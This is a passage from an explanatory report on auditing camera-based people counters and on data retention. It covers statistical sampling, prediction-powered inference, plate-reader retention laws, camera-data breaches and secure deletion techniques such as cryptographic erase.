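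The ONS used both kinds of sampling for its traffic cameras. *Estimating Vehicle and Pedestrian Activity from Town and City Traffic Cameras* (Chen, Grimstead and colleagues, 2021) reports that one group of staff volunteers labelled images picked at random, while a second labelled random images from assigned times of day to study the effect of lighting. Together they labelled 4,054 images. The 2,104 images from North East England contained 9,968 cars but only 57 cyclists and 43 motorcyclists. A recall of 90% measured on 43 motorcyclists has a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The published comparison of detection models used 1,700 daytime images from London, so it can't show which model works best at night.

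Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one. If 20 of the shop's 185 people are children, the difference in the detector's recall between children and adults has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the shop would notice only a very large gap. A vendor that combined results from 100 similar shops could reduce the margin to 1.4 points. The vendor would not need the images, because each shop can label its own and send only the tallies. Keeping the images in the shops matters most for attributes such as skin tone, because a file of labelled pictures would be more sensitive than the original frames.

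### Frames that the software was unsure about

Many developers prefer to keep the frames in which the detector's confidence was low, or those that set off an alert. These frames are useful for retraining because the detector can learn most from hard cases, but they are a poor measure of accuracy. The error rate among low-confidence detections is much higher than the overall rate, and the sample omits everyone the detector missed entirely. For example, South Wales Police could work out how many of their facial recognition alerts were false, but not how many people on the watchlist had walked past without setting one off.

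Selecting by confidence can also expose far more people. If 2% of detections had low confidence scores, the shop would save 12,000 crops a day, or 360,000 a month. Some customers would be over-represented, because detectors tend to give the lowest scores to people who look unlike most of their training images. These may include wheelchair users, people carrying large loads or anyone in unusual clothing. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair visits every day, and a quarter of her frames get low scores. The shop would collect 900 images of her in a month, enough to reconstruct when she shops.

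An operator can use confidence scores without biasing the audit by stratifying the sample. It draws random frames from the high-confidence, low-confidence and empty groups, then weights each result by the size of its group. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which studies human ratings of quality, not cameras, suggests that little more is needed. In that paper, the apparent benefit of an elaborate method for choosing which items people should label depended on whether it was compared with simple stratification by score or with plain random sampling. The paper therefore recommends testing any such method against stratification and counting every label the method uses.

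### Combining a few labels with millions of outputs

The shop has human labels for 400 frames and the detector's output for 38.9 million. Prediction-powered inference uses both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the software's average over all the data and correct it by the average error that people find in a small random sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr)$$

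In the shop, $\hat{\theta}$ estimates the average number of people in view. $f$ is the detector's count for a frame, $\tilde{X}_i$ are the $N$ unlabelled frames, $X_i$ are the $n$ labelled ones, and $Y_i$ is the human count. The 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the detector's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ that of its counts. The second term almost vanishes when $N$ is in the millions. The margin from human labels alone would depend on $\sigma^2_Y$, the variance of the true counts, which is usually much larger than the variance of a good detector's errors.

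Suppose the detector misses one person in ten, draws no false boxes, and reports an average of 0.417 people per frame. In the labelled frames, its count is too low by about 0.046 on average, so the corrected figure is 0.463. If people appear independently, the margin of error from 400 human-labelled frames alone is 0.067, or 14% of the corrected figure. Combining those labels with the detector's output reduces the margin to 0.021, or less than 5%. Matching that with human labels alone would take 4,000 frames.

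This suits a system that deletes its images, because the first sum needs only a running total of the detector's counts. In principle the shop could match the precision of 400 ordinary frames by labelling 40, but those 40 would contain about two of the detector's misses, too few for the formula to be reliable.

The correction makes the count more accurate but does not improve the estimate of the detector's error rate. That estimate still comes only from the labelled frames, so a shop that wants to know whether its detector works at night needs as many night-time labels as before. The labelled frames must also be a fair sample of the period being counted, so June's labels cannot be used to correct December's counts. The detector must not have been trained on these frames either, so a shop that retrains on its audit sample needs a new sample.

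Later versions multiply the detector's counts by a weight $\lambda$ in both sums. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$ even if the model is biased, and a suitable $\lambda$ keeps the variance no larger than with human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs when the number of model outputs is fixed, as it is for a camera. A shop could use these formulas to save only as many frames as the audit requires.

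In *Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation*, Li, Irgau and colleagues (2025) applied the method to photographs to estimate average harvests for crop insurance in Africa, where workers cut and weigh samples from some fields. They trained a network to predict the yield from a photograph and used the predictions to supplement the weighed samples. This was as good as weighing up to 73% more fields for rice and 12% to 23% more for maize. They had no fields with photographs alone, so they simulated them by resampling their data. The photographs explained only 14% to 26% of the variation in yield within an insurance zone. A people detector that misses one person in ten explains about 90% of the variation between frames, so it would help much more. In social science, *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* (2025) applies a related correction to news images.

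Other methods choose which images to label based on how many objects the detector finds in them. *DISCount* did this with a fixed detector, while *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) retrains the detector as labels come in. It picks images with probability proportional to the predicted count and divides each human count by that probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In a photograph of a flock of tree swallows cut into 1,426 tiles, labelling 50 tiles gave an estimate of 11,977 ± 1,076 birds, compared with a true count of 12,486. A detector trained on 50 random tiles and used alone was wrong by 33% on average. The method also beat an estimator modelled on prediction-powered inference, which used a fixed detector and labels from random tiles.

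It suits a shop less well. Frames chosen in proportion to the number of people in them would show about 1.5 people each instead of 0.46, so 400 frames would expose nearly 600 people. A frame in which the detector found nobody would never be chosen, so anyone it missed there would be left out of the estimate, unless the shop gave such frames a minimum chance of selection. Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Model-Assisted Multi-Target Estimation in Large Image Collections*, also found that random sampling with a model-based correction did better when there were very few labels or many quantities to estimate. A shop that uses a few hundred frames to estimate figures for evenings, children and pushchairs is in that position.

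### Checks that keep no images

The simplest check is to have a person at the door count visitors with a clicker. This tests the whole system, including the tracker and the counting line, and ten hours of counting covers about 3,570 visitors without saving their images. Errors can cancel out in the totals, though. If the system misses 20 people and counts 20 others twice, its total will still match the clicker's, so staff should compare counts over short periods as well as the whole day.

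Clicker counts can also serve as the labels in prediction-powered inference. The shop could have someone count entries during 40 random ten-minute periods in a month, which takes under seven hours. If each period has about 60 entries and the software's error per period has a standard deviation of two people, the shop can estimate the average error to within about 0.6 of a person, or 1% of entries, and use that estimate to correct the month's total.

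Staged tests are better for rare cases. Volunteers walk through the door after dark, with a pushchair, in a wheelchair or close behind someone else, and the organiser knows how many entries there should be. If the counter catches all 60 passes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three. Sixty passes by the same three volunteers would be weaker evidence, since those three may be easy to detect. Volunteers who know about the test may also walk more neatly than shoppers.

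A second sensor, such as an infrared beam across the doorway, can run all the time without recording images, though it may count two people side by side as one. When its count differs from the camera's, the shop can send someone to count with a clicker.

The ONS checked its anonymous vehicle counts against number-plate cameras, which work by recognising individual vehicles. According to Data Science Campus' *Estimating vehicle and pedestrian activity from town and city traffic cameras* (2020), the plate system counts a vehicle when the same plate passes both ends of a stretch of road. The team chose short stretches that also had an ordinary traffic camera. That camera supplied one image every ten minutes, and the team assumed each image covered 30 seconds of driving, so it divided the plate counts by 20.

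For March to May 2020, Chen, Grimstead and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the two series. Part of that agreement came from the collapse in traffic during the first lockdown, which any working counter would have recorded. Over rolling seven-day windows the average correlation was 0.91, or 0.93 after a filter removed parked cars and other stationary objects. Those windows still include daily rush hours, which both systems would almost certainly detect. The comparison also couldn't show whether the counts were at the right level, because the factor of 20 was an assumption.

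The ONS couldn't use number plates to check its pedestrian counts, so it compared them with Google's data on people's movements. The two sources agreed on when activity rose and fell but differed markedly in level. For vehicles, the ONS also used figures from 275 automatic traffic count sites run for the Department for Transport. It concluded that its own counts were always too low and were better for showing trends than absolute numbers.

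The ONS needed only vehicle totals for its check against number plates, though somebody had to read the plates to produce those totals. An office could similarly compare its camera's hourly count with the number of staff badges used at the gate, leaving the names in the gate system.

Kamali and colleagues relied on a weaker check. They judged that the system worked reasonably well in Sweden because few cameras were out of service and the counts showed familiar patterns, such as weekday rush hours. A detector that misses pedestrians in the dark could pass this check, because its low counts would look like a quiet evening.

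None of these checks would reveal a fault in the privacy measures. To check whether number plates or faces were recognisable in its images, the ONS team had to record 24 hours of images from every camera and examine them by eye.

### When the sample gets out

Images that people look at can also leak. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum photographed a woman on the toilet and a young child at home. The images went to Scale AI, a company that hires workers around the world to label data, and workers in Venezuela reportedly posted some of them in private Facebook and Discord groups. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) describes the leak, drawing on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which obtained 15 screenshots.

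Pringle (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the robots belonged to a trial whose participants were employees and paid volunteers. The participants had agreed to help collect data, but their agreement did not control who saw it. According to extracts from the investigation published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a labeller had put a black circle over the woman's face. Nobody had hidden the faces in the other pictures of people, including the child's.

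iRobot was gathering training data and not an audit sample, but an audit sample takes the same route if the operator sends it out for labelling. Each company along the way may hold copies that the operator can't delete. The shop has little reason to take that risk, since 400 frames, most of them empty, would take one employee two or three hours.

Labelling frames in-house still carries privacy risks. In 2023 Reuters reported, from interviews with former employees, that Tesla staff had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system. In a small town, the employee who labels the shop's frames will know some of the people in them. Someone from another branch could do the labelling on a computer that blocks downloads. The shop could also lower the frames' resolution before anyone opens them, since a labeller who only has to draw boxes rarely needs to see a face.

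Publishing a sample takes more care than keeping one, even when people are not its subject. Before Li and colleagues released about 7,000 photographs of rice and maize fields, they checked every one by hand and removed about 80 that showed identifiable people.

Operators can also forget to delete a sample. Mappedin still had its calibration videos of mall visitors when the Canadian investigators arrived, so an audit frame needs a deletion date as soon as the device saves it.

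## Setting retention periods and making deletion work

Whatever a camera system stores, from audit frames to event records, needs a retention period, the time after which the organisation must delete it. If visitors arrive at a steady rate, the amount in storage is the daily intake $N$ times the retention period $R$:

$$S = N \times R$$

At 5,000 person-visits a day, 30 days of the shop's video holds 150,000 person-visits, 72 hours holds 15,000, and one hour of opening time holds about 357. A shorter period also leaves fewer visits to link. If a customer comes in every day, someone could connect 435 pairs of her visits in a 30-day archive, compared with three pairs in a 72-hour archive.

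### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not count copies that have left the archive. If a manager exports one hour of video a week to look into a theft and never deletes the clips, the folder holds about 18,600 person-visits after a year, more than the whole 72-hour archive.

It also ignores intruders who stay and watch the live camera, and long intrusions happen. In December 2020 an intruder installed malware in the cloud systems of Verkada, a Californian company that sells internet-connected security cameras. Verkada took three weeks to notice, according to Mondaq's summary of the US government's complaint. In March 2021 another intruder got in through an administrator-level account, watched live cameras and stole customers' personal information. The complaint refers to more than 150,000 cameras, but Verkada told CyberInsider that the hackers had probably reached only 97. A three-week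 intrusion at the shop would expose 255,000 person-visits with a 30-day archive and 120,000 with a 72-hour one.

Verkada's 2024 settlement with the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, requires the company to run a full security programme. According to the Justice Department, outsiders must assess the programme regularly. The $2.95 million penalty was for marketing emails, not for the breach.

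A retention period also doesn't control who watches the video before it is deleted. In a 2023 case, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, had let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine view any customer's videos, and that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women, some from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds. A 72-hour limit would have left that employee with fewer old videos to browse, but the employee could still have watched new ones every day.

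### Limits from three minutes to 60 days

Lawmakers and regulators have set very different retention periods. Most of the recent American rules concern number-plate readers, cameras that record the plate, time and place of each passing vehicle. Flock Safety is the largest supplier in the dispute, and thousands of police agencies can search its network. To compare the limits, the table applies each one to the shop's 5,000 visits a day.

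| Rule or proposal | Limit | Person-visits the shop would hold |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, plate readers | 3 minutes | About 18 |
| Campaigners' proposal in New York, plate readers | 48 hours | 10,000 |
| EDPB guidelines, video | 72 hours, longer with stronger reasons | 15,000 |
| Flock default since August 2026 | 7 days | 35,000 |
| Virginia, Washington and Connecticut, plate readers | 21 days | 105,000 |
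| Oregon, plate readers; Flock's earlier default | 30 days | 150,000 |
| Arkansas, private plate readers | 60 days | 300,000 |

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) advise erasing video automatically after a few days in most cases, because an owner usually discovers damage to property within a day or two. An organisation may keep video longer, but the further it goes past 72 hours, the more it has to justify the need. Nor can every shop keep video for 72 hours by default. In the guidelines' example, the owner of a small shop would notice vandalism the same day, so 24 hours is enough, though a closed weekend or a holiday could justify more.

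New Hampshire lets police scan passing number plates for one purpose, comparing them with lists of stolen cars and wanted or missing people. The comparison takes seconds, so the retention limit can be short. The New Hampshire General Court's statute, *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, requires police to purge each read within three minutes so that it can't be recovered. They may keep a read until the courts finish with the case if it led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or if it identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast. The devices must also be incapable of photographing the people in the car.

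New Hampshire banned plate readers in 2007. In 2014 supporters proposed the three-minute limit, but the state's House rejected it and voted 214 to 135 not to reconsider the subject that year, as Vermont Public's *No License Plate Readers In New Hampshire, Lawmakers Rule* (2014) reported. Legislators accepted the limit in 2016, with an expiry date of 1 January 2027. The New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026), a law approved in May, removed the expiry date.

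The 21-day retention limits seem to reflect political compromise more than measurement of how long the data is needed. Virginia's legislature passed a 21-day limit in 2025, and the governor asked for 30 days instead. The House refused by 47 votes to 46, according to Land Line, and the governor signed the bill unchanged. Washington adopted 21 days in March 2026, and the American Immigration Council's *Washington Enacts the Driver Privacy Act* notes that advocates called this a compromise. Connecticut's 21-day limit took effect on 1 October 2026.

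An Oregon law of 31 March 2026 limits retention of license plate reader data to 30 days, except for data tied to a criminal investigation or court proceeding, Hoodline (2026) reports. The law also lets residents sue vendors that sell or misuse the data, according to Nanguneri's *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (2026). Arkansas, one of three states to pass a plate reader law in 2025, lets landowners and businesses run plate readers if they delete the data after 60 days, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025).

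Other attempts have failed or are still under way. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2025, and the legislature let another die in 2026. That was the legislature's fifth failure to regulate these cameras, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). The New York campaign for a 48-hour limit began in November 2026 (Campbell, *NY civil liberties groups push for 48-hour limit*, 2026).

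### How soon anyone needs the footage

Flock's default retention period was 30 days for nine years. On 13 August 2026 its chief executive announced a new default of seven days. Langley (2026) justifies the change in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* by saying that more than 90% of police searches without a full plate number take place within a week. Existing customers keep their current period, so the change mainly affects new customers and those who choose to switch. Fortune (2026) links the announcement to privacy criticism and documented police abuse of the system. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that puts the network at more than 120,000 cameras, argues that many of the changes fall short.

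The 90% figure supports a short default, but it comes from the company, without the data behind it. It counts searches rather than solved cases, and it leaves out searches for a full plate, which may reach further back because detectives already know whose car they are tracing. Most customers presumably also deleted everything after 30 days, so they could not run the searches that would have shown a need for older records.

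The share of plate reads that ever prove useful is harder to establish. California's state auditor found in 2020 that 99.9% of the 320 million plate images held by Los Angeles police showed vehicles that were not on a list of wanted cars when the camera recorded them. Some of those images may have helped in a later search, so the useful share could be higher than 0.1%. New Hampshire's statute requires agencies to report their matches and the outcomes each year, but not the number of plates read, so the share cannot be calculated from those reports either.

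Investigators have a serious argument for keeping everything longer. A family may discover a burglary only after returning from a two-week holiday, and a victim of assault may take a month to go to the police. Detectives may not realise that one car links five robberies until after the fifth. Footage can also clear a suspect, who may first hear of the accusation after the recording has been deleted. Deleting video too early is irreversible, whereas an organisation that has kept it too long can still delete it. If old records matter most in cases with few other leads, such as killings and abductions, then a percentage that counts a murder and a stolen bicycle equally understates the value of those records.

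Flock's Evidence Mode lets detectives move the records for an active case into separate long-term storage. This helps with investigations that run for months, but not with crimes that come to light late, because nobody can ask to preserve a record before knowing that it matters. Keeping records long enough to solve some of those crimes means storing the movements of everyone who drove past. The German court's reasoning that plate checks are more serious when they affect more people applies more strongly when police keep the records of drivers who matched nothing.

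A shop's choice is easier, because its losses are smaller and it can measure its own needs. Suppose staff look at old video 20 times a month, after the same delays as Flock's customers. Extending the retention period from seven days to 30 would allow at most two more searches a month, and the shop would hold footage of another 115,000 person-visits at all times.

To replace that guess, the shop can record for a few months how old the footage is each time someone requests it. Staff must also record the requests they cannot meet, because otherwise a shop with a 72-hour limit will only have records of requests for footage up to 72 hours old. If the shop logs 60 requests and none is for older footage, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of requests that would need it.

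### From expiry to erasure

Many video recorders delete the oldest video by recording over it when the disk is full, so the size of the disk sets the retention period. At 2 megabits a second, the shop's video takes up 21.6 gigabytes a day, so a one-terabyte disk holds 46 days of video, even if the notice at the door gives a limit of 30. The disk holds more days if the camera compresses quiet night-time scenes more tightly. The recorder therefore also needs a time limit.

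Cloud services use expiry rules, which delete each file a set time after its creation. Colwell (2026) explains in *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?* that Flock relies on Amazon's version of these rules so that deletion doesn't depend on staff remembering. Amazon's rules count in whole days and round up to the next midnight, so they could not enforce a three-minute limit. If the customer has switched on versioning, which keeps earlier copies of files, an ordinary expiry rule only hides the current copy, and the customer needs another rule to delete the hidden copies.

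Camera footage can remain recoverable after its retention period ends, as a case in Arizona shows. Nancy Guthrie disappeared from her home near Tucson on 1 February 2026. Her Google Nest doorbell camera had no paid subscription, and the free plan keeps short clips for three to six hours, depending on the model. The local sheriff first said that the system had overwritten the data, according to WBHM's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage*. On 10 February the FBI released video of a masked, armed person at her door. Its director said that investigators had recovered the video from "residual data located in backend systems" (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026, *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie’s smart camera was disconnected*). Google's engineers needed several days to recover it, and investigators did not know whether they would succeed, according to Gold and Stelter's *How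 Google played a key role in recovering the video*.

Google has not explained how the video survived. The most likely explanation comes from security expert Alex Stamos in CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered*. He suggests that the system marks expired video for deletion, may not remove the files for days, and overwrites the data only when it needs the space. Another expert, Patrick Jackson, speculates that a tampering alert may have led Google to keep the clip. Under either explanation, the published period of three to six hours was how long customers could view their video, not how long Google held it. The recovery gave investigators their breakthrough, which is the most sympathetic argument for longer storage. It also means that people who relied on the published period were misinformed about how long their recordings lasted.

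### Backups and derived data

Suppose the shop deletes video after 72 hours but backs up the disk every night and keeps each backup for 30 days. The last backup that contains a frame keeps it for about 30 days after the live copy is deleted, so the real retention period is about 33 days, and the shop holds 165,000 person-visits instead of 15,000. The simplest fix is to leave video out of the backups. If the shop restores an old backup after a failure, it has to run the deletion again to remove the expired video.

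Software also makes new data from video, including thumbnails, search indexes, written descriptions and embeddings. An expiry rule on the video folder does not delete these, which is how face embeddings from Cadillac Fairview's malls remained after the pictures were deleted. Each derived record should carry the time of the original frame and expire with it. Chen (2026) explains in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* that Connecticut's 21-day legal limit covers images, vehicle attributes, locations, time stamps and anything else derived from the system. Agencies may keep traffic data longer if it is de-identified, aggregated or summarised. The FTC went further with Ring, requiring it to delete face embeddings from before 2018 and the algorithms it had developed from videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully.

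When a person asks an organisation to delete their image, European regulators accept blurring as erasure if nobody can ever recover the image, according to Clarip's *EDPB Issues Guidance on Video Under GDPR*. The light blur that Mahloujifar and colleagues reversed on number plates would fail that test, but a solid fill should pass.

### Flash memory and encryption keys

Edge devices usually store data on flash memory, such as an SD card or a solid-state drive, which can't overwrite old data in place. Flash writes in small pages but erases in much larger blocks, so when a program overwrites a file, the drive's controller writes the new version to fresh pages, marks the old ones as stale, and erases their block later. The controller also holds spare blocks that the operating system can't see. In 2011 Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested standard methods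 of overwriting a single file on solid-state drives and found that between 4% and 75% of the file's contents remained on the chips.

Small records can stay on a memory card longest. Continuous video fills a 64-gigabyte card in three days, so the controller constantly has to reuse old blocks. The shop's event records total half a megabyte a day and would take about 350 years to fill the same card. Other software also writes to the card, so some blocks may be reused sooner, but the shop cannot know when the controller will erase a particular stale block.

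Encryption avoids the problem if the device encrypts all data before writing it and destroys the key when the data expires. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once, including stale blocks and backups. The US standards agency NIST calls this cryptographic erase. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the second revision of NIST's standard SP 800-88, sets out three levels of sanitisation. "Clear" overwrites the storage that a user can reach and stops ordinary recovery tools. "Purge", which includes cryptographic erase, is meant to prevent recovery even with laboratory techniques. "Destroy" means shredding or burning the device.

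The revision refers to other standards for most techniques but covers cryptographic erase in more detail. It adds guidance on wiping keys and on when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable (NIST, 2025). This guidance matters because one surviving copy of the key makes the whole archive readable again. If the device keeps its key in an ordinary file on the same flash card, deleting that file may leave the key in a stale block.

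NIST wrote the standard for people disposing of equipment, but the shop can also use the technique to delete footage on a schedule. It could create a new key every hour, keep the keys in a security chip designed to erase them, and destroy each one after 72 hours. At 32 bytes a key, 72 keys take up about 2.3 kilobytes. Destroying a key does not delete a clip that someone has already decrypted and exported, or a frame that the operating system wrote to disk before encryption.

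### Legal holds

A legal hold requires an organisation to suspend deletion of material that a court case or investigation may need. The safe way to apply one is to copy the relevant clip to a separate store with its own key and keep deleting everything else on schedule. A ten-minute clip from the shop contains footage of about 60 visits, whereas switching off deletion for six months would leave the shop with footage of 900,000.

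Connecticut's rules are an example of a well-designed hold. A supervising officer must approve it, and the agency must record its purpose and any case number. If prosecutors file no charges, the hold ends with the investigation. If there is a conviction but no prison sentence, it ends when the case and its direct appeals are over. If there is a prison sentence, it lasts until the last person jailed in the case is released, which could take decades.

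Open-records laws can also conflict with deletion. A judge in Skagit County, Washington, ruled in late 2025 that the public can request images from police plate readers, according to News From The States. Connecticut avoids the conflict by making the plate data confidential, but it keeps the logs of who used the system public.

### Logs that show deletion ran

Deletion can fail without anyone noticing. An administrator may rename a folder so that the expiry rule no longer matches it, or a camera's clock may jump ahead after a power cut so that its files appear to come from next year. A deletion program should therefore log the number of items removed, any errors and the age of the oldest item left each time it runs. The log should not list the deleted plates or times, because that would preserve the data.

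A log entry shows only that the program issued a delete command, and the data may still be there. A separate program can check the age of the oldest file in storage each day and raise an alarm if a 72-hour archive contains anything from four days ago. The shop can also film a printed test card, wait for the recording to expire, and have a technician try to recover it from the disk, the cloud account and the backups. This test would catch leftover data like that found in the Nest case, at least on equipment the shop controls. For a vendor's servers, the shop depends on outside audits, which Flock offers as proof that it deletes data.

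Logs of who viewed the data should be kept longer than the data. Misuse may be discovered months later, when the footage an employee viewed no longer exists and the log is the only evidence. Langley says that recent reviews of unusual search activity on Flock's system have been associated with the arrests of several police officers. The company is requiring police customers to adopt this monitoring by the end of 2026, but an administrator at each agency still has to act on what it flags.
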